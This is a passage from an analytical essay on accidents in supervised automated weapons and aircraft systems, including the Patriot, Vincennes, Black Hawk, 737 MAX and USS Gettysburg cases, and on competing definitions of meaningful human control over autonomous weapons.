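The command centre treated the second battery's report as independent confirmation, but two radars that suffer from the same interference, and whose software classifies objects by the same rules, can make the same mistake. In terms of the earlier calculation, the second report may have had a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

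The two sources also differ on blame. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Both can be true, since a commander may reject a recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair and the board's reasoning a clear example of hindsight bias.

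### What the Army already knew

In 2004, Hawley's team studied both shootdowns after the commander of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They found that a series of tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software updates did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

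Training had also narrowed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Personnel practices made this worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions.

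The Defense Science Board emphasised the equipment more. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as in many earlier exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Links between Patriot and other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery does.

According to Hawley, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, first responded by barring the batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This cruder response protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the approval did. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the restriction was never tested against one.

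The Army later revised the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It then field-tested new software and a new command post, and Hawley reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were badly trained, so the result doesn't show how well the new design would have worked with well-trained crews. Ten years later Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

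### Iran Air 655

A supervisor can also fail when the correct data is available. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight climbing out of Bandar Abbas for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, tracking and weapons control. The captain had the authority to enforce the constraint against engaging civilian aircraft.

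The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14, and then that it was descending towards the ship. The F-14 report probably began when an operator left the identification equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft's code. Once the crew expected an attack, they misread what followed, an error the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

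The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and turning hard. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft as a possible threat. He had more time than the Tornado crew, and a glance at two successive altitude readings would have exposed the error. However, the large displays in front of him did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small screen and report it aloud, so the captain's process model depended on spoken reports from frightened people.

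Higher layers of the control structure had done little to keep airliners and warships apart. The flight had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the published timetable, and the *Vincennes* could not listen to the airport's control tower. The ship broadcast warnings on emergency frequencies, but these identified the airliner in a way its pilots might not have recognised.

The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, also followed the aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This is some evidence that the decision depended on the person making it. The comparison is imperfect, because the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

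### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Leveson devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* to a shootdown in which people chose the targets. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s destroyed two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were supervising both the fighters and the helicopters. The constraint was again not to fire on friendly aircraft.

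The controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier and knew they had entered the zone. The Black Hawks then flew among mountains, and the radar lost them at times. Shortly before the F-15 pilots reported a contact, a controller who believed the helicopters had landed removed their symbol from the display. When the pilots asked about the contact, the AWACS crew did not connect it with the Black Hawks.

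The fighters' electronic checks also failed to identify the helicopters as friendly. The helicopters were using the friend-or-foe code for flights outside the zone because nobody had told the Army pilots to change it at the border. The encrypted check gave at most a brief reply. The F-15 pilots then flew past to inspect the helicopters and mistook the Black Hawks, which were carrying extra fuel tanks, for Soviet-built Hinds. Several people on the AWACS could have intervened during the about eight minutes between the first radar contact and the shots, but none did.

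Leveson traces this silence to the control structure. One controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for aircraft inside it, but the helicopters often stayed on the first controller's frequency after they crossed the border. Each controller could reasonably think that the other was handling the helicopters. A rule required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but commanders had allowed Army helicopters to go in earlier, and the F-15 pilots did not know this. These habits had developed over nearly three years without an accident, much as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict.

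The case is a useful comparison because no fast machine was involved. The supervisors had minutes to act and full authority, the targets were slow, and a person fired the weapons. The failure still resembles the Patriot shootdowns, with missing codes, radios that could not connect and higher commanders who had not told one unit what another was doing. Some apparent problems with supervising automation therefore come from poor control structures and can occur without automation.

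### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had to supervise an automatic function that pushed the nose down while they tried to raise it. The function, called MCAS, was software that moved the tailplane to lower the nose when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had MCAS rely on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, near Jakarta, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157.

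The pilots had the authority and the means to stop MCAS. A thumb switch countered each nose-down movement, and two other switches cut power to the motor. But MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain countered the system more than 20 times but, as far as investigators could tell, did not work out what was happening.

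Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots as the last safeguard and assumed they would recognise the movement and respond correctly within about four seconds, in line with guidance from the US aviation regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement but not to the sensor failure that caused it, which also made the control column shake and set off several misleading warnings. A US congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

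Between the two crashes, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the cut-off switches. The crew of the Ethiopian flight used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tailplane by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The information from Boeing was not enough, because the crew also needed time and a workable way to act.

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the cut-off switches, so it was too incomplete to warn the next crew.

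### USS Gettysburg and Tower 22

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the inquiry found that the ship's friend-or-foe system was not working and that the crew on duty did not know it. The ship's crew on duty also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

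Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that after the first report of the engagement the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defence it was running. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The regional fleet commander admitted failing to assess the accumulated risk. The Navy later discovered that the friend-or-foe software fault affected ships across the fleet.

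The Navy published this inquiry in December 2025 along with three others from the same deployment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the two F/A-18 losses of 2025 to a brake failure and a broken arresting wire, so neither was a case of friendly fire.

Firing less often would have saved the aircraft in these cases, but failing to fire can also cause deaths. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the drone arrived as a friendly one was returning and that "no interceptor was fired". They present this as a failure to tell the two drones apart.

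The Army's investigation suggests a simpler reason, which is that the base had no interceptors to fire. Its only defences against drones were electronic systems for disabling or diverting them, according to a Washington Post article republished in Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*. Tower 22 had asked for an air defence system, but Army Central, the regional headquarters, had refused. Soldiers had seen small reconnaissance drones nearby for weeks and struggled to detect or disable them, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reports. The investigators still faulted the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", a finding that Responsible Statecraft considers hard to reconcile with the rest. The fatal inaction happened at headquarters months before the attack, and a quicker or better-informed officer at the base could not have made up for it.

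### Individual error and poor training

Many people would say, more simply, that these accidents happened because somebody made a bad decision or had not learned the job. The table lists what that explanation has to account for.

| Accident | Last person or crew able to prevent it | Their mistaken belief | Earlier failure above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Ship's captain | A fighter was descending towards the ship | Poor separation of airliners and warships |
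| Black Hawks | F-15 pilots and AWACS crew | The helicopters were Iraqi, or someone else was following them | Divided responsibility, unshared rules |
| Tornado | Patriot crew | A missile was attacking the battery | Broad criteria, missing codes and links |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director | A missile was approaching, and "ready" would not fire | Known classification errors, narrow training |
| 737 MAX | Pilots | Lion Air crew: unaware that MCAS existed | One sensor, assumed reaction time |
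| F/A-18, 2024 | Ship's captain | Friendly jets were missiles | Faulty equipment, little joint training |
| Tower 22 | Nobody at the base, once the drone was close | Leaders reportedly underestimated the danger | Refused request for air defences |

Individual error explains the *Vincennes* case best. The correct altitude was available on the ship, the crew had time to read it, and another captain reached the right conclusion. Individual error also explains part of the *Gettysburg* case, where investigators judged the captain against the information available at the time. It explains the Tornado case poorly, because the crew followed their rules and another crew with the same training and equipment would probably have fired too. The 2003 F/A-18 case falls in between, since a more alert director might have remembered which mode the batteries were in, but the system's design made forgetting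 it fatal.

Different Patriot crews made similar mistakes in tests before the war, in the war and in tests afterwards. Replacing the people didn't solve the problem, which suggests that it didn't lie with individuals. The safe Lion Air flight seems to point the other way, since a different crew survived the same fault. But it is weaker evidence, because that crew had an extra pilot by luck, and an airline can't plan to have one whenever a sensor fails.

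Poor training is a much better explanation, at least for Patriot. Every inquiry that examined the Patriot crews' preparation found it inadequate, and the Army's own board said so bluntly. This explanation is largely compatible with Leveson's, in which training is one of the ways a higher layer controls a lower one. The two differ only over whether better training would have been enough. It might have been enough in the case of the F/A-18. But even with better training, the Mode 1 codes would not have been loaded, the *Gettysburg*'s friend-or-foe system would still have needed repair, and Tower 22 would still have lacked an interceptor. Airlines also could not train their pilots on software that Boeing had not told them about.

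Hawley has argued for better Patriot training for decades, and wants it to be longer and built around hard cases. But he doubts that training can fully solve the problem, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". His evidence comes mainly from crews who never received the training he recommends, so it supports his case for better training more than his doubt that training would be enough.

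### How often supervision fails

All or nearly all of these cases were recorded because something went wrong. When an officer sees that a track is an airliner and presses "hold", there is usually no wreckage or inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them.

The number of wrongful shootdowns equals the number of times the machine selects a friendly target multiplied by the share of those mistakes that supervisors miss. Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003 could mean that the machine made two such mistakes and the operators missed both, or that it made 200 and the operators caught 198. The accident reports would look the same in both cases, even though supervision would be worthless in the first and excellent in the second.

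The published accident rates do not measure how well human supervision works. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, and the Army rightly considered this 18% rate unacceptable. The risk to a pilot was about one in 20,000 per sortie, based on two losses in 41,000 sorties. Neither rate counts the mistakes that operators stopped, or the deaths that result when a supervisor wrongly holds fire, which are blamed on the enemy.

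The inquiries have limits. The Army withheld more than half of its Tower 22 report, and the Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the *Gettysburg*. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. An organisation that investigates itself has reasons to prefer some causes to others, though the military investigators here often harshly criticised their own services' training and equipment.

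These cases show that a qualified person with authority to stop a weapon is not a sufficient safeguard. In every case except Tower 22, someone had that authority and the accident still happened. Lack of time was rarely the only problem, since the captain of the *Vincennes* and the AWACS crew had minutes to act. But the cases do not show that the machines would have done better alone, since Patriot would still have fired at the Tornado in automatic mode with nobody able to intervene.

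Field tests could supply the missing number, because testers know how many friendly aircraft the machine misidentified and can count how many of those the crew saved. The Patriot tests that Hawley describes could have done this. He reports that crews continued to shoot down friendly aircraft in those tests, but he does not say how many they saved.

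## What "meaningful human control" means

The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information to use it well. Campaigners, some governments and even some defenders of automated weapons want a stronger kind of control over them, usually called "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires.

### Article 36 and the origin of the term

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, which was responding to two statements by the UK government. A defence minister had told Parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be only a small technical step to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal.

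The statements are compatible if "human control" means only that a person sets the mission. The group replied that somebody sets some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so this can't be enough. It listed three requirements and said there might be others:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
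- **Action.** A person must take a positive action to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

These requirements apply to each "individual attack". One attack may include several objects, but the group believes control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration.

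Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that this left it unclear whether the control was over the weapon system, its "critical functions" (selecting and attacking targets), or each attack. A captain who decides when to switch on an automatic gun controls the weapon system in one sense, but may not control any particular shot.

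### How much the operator must know

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a demanding standard under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone. A definition that rules out most of past warfare, they argue, does not help to identify what automation has changed. They propose three components instead:

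1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot, but the control is "far from meaningful". A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot combines their output with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

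This account fits ordinary military practice much better than the 2014 standard. Its weakness is that Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that few people object to and looked for what their users have in common, so those weapons were bound to pass. They count supervised air defences among these weapons, on the grounds that trained operators understand the systems' behaviour and limits. The Patriot crews in 2003 lacked that understanding because their training had left out the system's known classification errors. Judged by the third component, Patriot was therefore not under meaningful human control. The components are better suited to judging a particular crew with a particular weapon than air defences in general.

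### Tracking and tracing

The definitions so far concentrate on the operator. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) considers the operator and the machine together. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The theory requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. The first requirement can fail when, for example, a person with severe agoraphobia sees a good reason to go outside and help someone but is unable to act on it. The paper adapts the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

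The tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The system must get the right answer on the actual facts, and it must be such that it would also have done so if the facts had been different. For example, if it matters whether children are near a target, the system must register their presence or absence, and change its behaviour when the facts give its users a reason to change their plans.

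Software trained to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this test. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to recognise snow. It classified new pictures of the same kind correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The fire controller at the invented battery had a similar fault, because the features it treated as signs of a missile also fitted the medical helicopter.

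The tracing condition requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one suitable person involved in its design or use. Responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a suitable person must know what the system can and cannot do, be able to act, and understand that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour.

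The system may track the reasons of a designer, a commander or a legislator rather than those of its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad goals. They consider such control necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient.

### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject any single standard for all weapons. They derive three roles that a human must always keep:

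- A **fail-safe actor** prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm to them. This role comes from the law of war.
- An **accountability attractor** is a person whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon did something unlawful.
- A **moral agency enactor** ensures that a moral agent, which a machine is not, makes the decisions about people's lives. This role comes from the idea of human dignity.

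They then adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey to describe how people and software might share the work.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
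| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | Only for defence against objects, such as missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless the limits on place and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. The rules would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The ability to learn, act in a swarm or wait in the air for a target would be a reason to require a higher level of human control.

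In one borderline case on the scale, a person fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini still attribute the choice of targets to that person, but not when Brimstone, a British missile, searches a designated area for anything that fits its target description. The Royal Air Force found that an early version, which worked only in this way, was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so it had the missile modified to let a person mark the target with a laser.

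This is the most practical of the accounts, because it gives an answer for a given weapon in a given place. But a level, like the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", describes only how the work is divided, not how much time or information the officer has. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly deal with this by also requiring displays that people can understand, reasons for each machine recommendation, and training in the weapon's limits.

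### Control spread across an organisation

All these levels concern whoever is closest to the weapon, but other people may exercise much of the control. When an aircraft bombs a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen the target days earlier, and the pilot carries out their decision. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that any useful account of human control must recognise that decisions are spread across people in this way. As Calvert summarises the argument, a person can exercise control without any direct link to the weapon.

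In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco makes a similar case and divides a weapon's life into stages. Designers set the limits of its behaviour, planners decide whether to use it in a particular area, and operators supervise it there. Trabucco also criticises all three of Article 36's requirements, arguing that the law of war already requires adequate information, that requiring a human to act before every attack gives up the speed that justified the automation, and that accountability comes after the attack and so can't affect the weapon's behaviour.

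The criticism of accountability goes too far. Designers and commanders who expect to answer for a weapon may test it more thoroughly, although holding pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Trabucco is right that requiring a human action before every shot has a drawback, but whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how quickly the weapon has to respond.

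Ekelhof also cautioned that trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control. When many people share a decision, each can assume that someone else has checked it. The two AWACS controllers over Iraq may have made this assumption about the Black Hawks. Spreading control across an organisation therefore works only if somebody assigns each check to a person and makes sure that person can do it.

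Calvert, a transport researcher, tries to turn these ideas into guidance that engineers can use. The paper draws on research into weapons, automated cars and healthcare, and sets out nine principles:

1. Distinguish people close to the operation, such as users, from distant ones, such as designers and regulators.
2. Meet the tracing condition.
3. Meet the tracking condition.
4. Consider the whole system, including how its parts interact.
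5. Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them in service.
6. Keep improving control, through changes to the design and through users' experience.
7. Involve a broad range of the people with a stake in the system.
8. Make clear how the human and the machine share the work.
9. Provide redundancy, so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

Calvert notes that earlier theory lacked redundancy. Adding it is valuable for air defence, where an officer who sees only the classifier's label is a poor backup for the classifier. The principles list what designers should consider, but they don't specify how much knowledge, time or redundancy is enough.

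### Wood's case for control without live oversight

If commanders and designers can control a weapon from a distance, perhaps nobody has to watch it at all. Wood (2026) defends this conclusion in an article first published online in November 2025. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People control many tools that they can't correct after use, such as grenades, long-range artillery and anti-tank mines.
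2. They control these tools because they understand them well enough to foresee roughly what will happen, and can limit where, when and how they use them.
3. A commander can understand and limit a weapon that selects its own targets in the same way.

Therefore such a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can intervene after its launch.

Wood imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration but can't tell them from bulldozers. A careful commander could send it out at night, away from building sites. If it still hit a bulldozer, the commander would have controlled the weapon but not the outcome. Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. Control depends on people writing the rules that the weapon follows, which the philosopher Sean Welsh calls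 the "policy loop". They need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries out those rules.

Wood calls a system "will-extending" when it carries out what a competent user has decided, and "will-offloading" when it leads the user to stop deciding. Software that only recommends targets can still be will-offloading, because people who defer to its recommendations no longer make the judgement that their approval is supposed to express.

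Wood also argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks is a disguised ban, because it would prohibit missile defences that few people object to. Wood thinks the tracking condition also demands too much. If a thermostat's owner forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, the thermostat will not account for the colleague's needs, but the owner still controls it.

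Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracking applies to the thermostat and its owner together, and the owner can turn up the heating. Wood anticipates something like this reply by supposing that the owner can set the thermostat only in the morning. The disagreement is then about whether control must continue after the last opportunity to intervene.

The answer probably depends on how much can change in the meantime. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. During that time the enemy might move a radar next to a school. A commander who launches such a weapon has to be confident that the area will still match their picture of it hours later. At the invented battery, the flight corridors set in the morning no longer matched what headquarters wanted in the afternoon.

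Wood accepts that precautions have to increase with distance and delay. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and does not recommend using any particular weapon. Within these limits, Wood shows that live oversight is not always necessary. The argument is less convincing about what makes control meaningful. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently, but also requires users to be able to foresee the results reasonably well, which a person firing blindly can't do. Foresight is the better standard, because without it almost any weapon that responds to a trigger would qualify.

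### What human control is for

Some of these disagreements arise because people want human control for different reasons. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, observes that supporters of human control usually appeal to safety, precision, responsibility and dignity. Davidovic's fuller list has five purposes, each of which suggests a different place for the human.

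| Purpose | What it requires of the human |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | To be wherever tests show that a person reduces errors, which may be nowhere near the final decision |
| Responsibility and accountability | To be identifiable as the person who answers for a decision, at whatever stage it occurs |
| Morality and dignity | To make the final decision about whether someone dies |
| Democratic engagement and consent | To be among the people affected, with enough understanding to challenge the system |
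| Institutional stability | To be visible, so that the public trusts the institution |

A design can serve one purpose of human control and defeat another. Suppose headquarters orders a named officer at the invented battery to sign for every shot. Investigators would know whom to question, so the order may serve accountability. But signing takes time and gives the officer no new information, so more missiles would get through and no additional helicopters would be saved. Suppose instead that tests show the battery makes fewer mistakes without the officer. Removing the officer would serve safety, but anyone who thinks only a person should decide to kill would still object.

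Institutional stability is the most troubling purpose of human control over a weapon. A person at the console mainly to reassure the public may do that well without preventing any accidents, and the reassurance may make it harder to argue for a better safeguard.

Dignity is less of an issue when the target is a missile, which helps explain why many people who oppose automated weapons tolerate missile defences. This holds only if the target really is a missile, and the Tornado was a crewed aircraft.

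### Two test cases

Two hypothetical cases help to compare the accounts.

**The ship's gun.** A warship has a radar-directed gun similar to Phalanx. When missiles threaten the ship, the captain switches the gun to automatic, and it fires at fast objects on course to hit the ship. An officer can stop it. The crew has trained with the gun, knows its limits and has checked that no friendly aircraft is nearby.

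In one example, software recommends vehicles in a city as targets, and no weapon fires without an officer's approval. The officer's screen shows each vehicle's position and a score, and the officer approves or rejects one vehicle every few seconds.

| Account | Is the ship's gun under control? | Is the hurried officer in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Unclear. Yes if switching it on starts a single attack, no if every shot needs its own human action | No. The officer acts, but without adequate information |
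| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes. Trained people decide when to use it and can turn it off | No. The decisions are not informed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if the gun and crew would spare a friendly aircraft that appeared, and a responsible person understands the gun | Probably not. The officer can't respond to reasons that the software misses |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, at level 4, if states agree on the exception | No. The officer can't act as a fail-safe, and level 3 is too low for unplanned targets in a city |
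| Ekelhof | Probably, if earlier decisions about its use were sound | Only if other people examined the targets beforehand |
| Calvert | Probably, if training, roles and backups are adequate | Probably not. The officer lacks the knowledge to intervene and adds little redundancy |
| Wood | Yes. It carries out the captain's decision | No, if the officer simply defers to the software |

Several of these verdicts are close to what the writers say. Wood accepts defensive systems like the gun, as do Horowitz and Scharre, and Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Phalanx by name. Article 36 is more cautious about ship defences. It notes that defenders of these systems point to the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long it runs, and complains that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting those limits. On the hurried officer, Article 36 (2015) says that control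 must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The remaining verdicts come from applying the definitions.

The gun does better on nearly every account of meaningful human control, even though its supervisor is only "on the loop" and the officer is "in the loop", labels that usually suggest the officer has more control. People have made the important decisions about the gun in advance, for a narrow task in a place they have checked. In the city, those decisions are still open when each recommendation appears, and the officer has neither the time nor the information to make them.

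Small changes to the facts can alter the verdicts. If friendly helicopters regularly flew close to the ship, the gun would fail the tracking condition unless someone could reliably stop it in time. If the officer had ten minutes for each vehicle and live video from a separate source, the officer would be in control under most of the accounts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account oddly implies that the targeting system would be under meaningful human control no matter how carelessly the officer clicked, provided the software itself responded to all the relevant reasons and its designers and commanders understood it. The designers and commanders would have the control, and the officer's presence would only mislead people about who had it.

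### Is the term too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". An engineer can't design a display from the word "meaningful", and two governments can agree to the same wording while planning very different weapons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini see some value in the vagueness of "meaningful human control", because it gives governments with different positions a common language for negotiation. That defence is fair for a term in its early years, but weaker once people try to use the term to design or inspect a system.

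A better reply is that the detailed accounts do lead to requirements. At the invented battery, the tracking condition requires a way to recognise a friendly aircraft outside the corridors, the fail-safe role requires a hold that works in time, and the tracing condition requires somebody who understands both the classifier and its errors. The objection is right about the bare phrase. It is also right about numbers, since none of these accounts settles how many seconds an officer needs or how many wrongful engagements are too many. Someone has to decide those numbers for each system, using evidence from tests.

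### Can human control make a weapon less safe?

Davidovic argues that some systems work better without a human in the loop, such as ship defences that have to react faster than a person can. For these systems, safety would not be a reason to require a human. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing a single target and describing a class of targets if the evidence is equally good.

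The point about safety is correct wherever the evidence exists. For most weapons there is no such evidence, because nobody has published how many machine errors supervisors catch. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine that beats people on average may still make mistakes a person would easily notice, so a combination might do better than either alone. It might also do no better, as with Skitka's students, whose checking added almost nothing overall, so only testing the particular combination can show whether it helps.

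Davidovic's more original argument is that testing can weaken human control. For example, software might identify targets correctly, but testers distrust it whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus. If the developers found that people agreed with the software more often when the display left out the misleading object, they might remove that object from the display. After many such changes, operators would approve the right targets, but the developers would have shaped the display to produce that approval.

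Some of these changes are harmless. Removing a misleading light from a cockpit, for example, gives the pilot more control. But developers may also remove evidence an operator would need when the software is wrong. They could guard against this by testing each change on cases in which the software is wrong, and keeping the change only if operators still catch those errors.

### Who absorbs the blame?

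The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Requiring a human supervisor can create a moral crumple zone, because the hurried officer's name would be on every approval, while the people who chose the software and set the pace might not appear in the record.

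An Army board may have treated the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown this way when it recommended a reprimand, if Hawley is right that the batteries' automatic mode turned a preparatory order into a launch.

Most of the accounts guard against this by requiring information or ability as well as accountability. The crumple zone appears when an organisation adopts only the accountability requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. If the operator is not at fault, someone involved earlier may be responsible.

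But tracing responsibility back can also leave nobody responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how commanders, programmers and manufacturers could each say, perhaps truthfully, that their part was small or that nobody could have predicted the failure. After the Tornado shootdown, nobody faced charges or discipline. An organisation can reduce both risks by recording before deployment who is responsible for the classification criteria, the identification codes and the speed of review, and by giving those people the power to change them.

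### Comparison with the four conditions of control

Much of this matches the four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a means of action, a process model and feedback. Article 36's "information" supplies the process model and the feedback that keeps it accurate, and its "action" uses the means of action. The tracking condition requires the process model to stay accurate when circumstances change. A fail-safe actor must meet all four conditions at once.

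The definitions should give time more prominence. The 2014 standard that Horowitz and Scharre rejected mentions time to deliberate, but neither their three components nor Article 36's three requirements set a deadline for information to arrive. Any definition of meaningful control should require information to arrive early enough to affect the outcome, which did not happen for the officer at the invented battery.

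In other respects, meaningful human control on these accounts requires more than control in the engineering sense. A thermostat meets the four conditions, but nobody can hold it responsible. Leveson's conditions also allow any goal, whereas Horowitz and Scharre want the operator to have enough information to ensure lawfulness, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to respond to moral reasons. The four conditions include nothing like the demand that a human decide about life and death.

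A weapon can therefore satisfy a safety constraint without being under meaningful human control, or violate one while under such control. A metal stop on the gun's mount could prevent the gun from pointing at the ship's own helicopter deck, even if the crew had forgotten the stop was there. But Wood's careful commander may control the anti-tank weapon and still destroy a bulldozer with someone inside.

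## Limits set before the automated system acts

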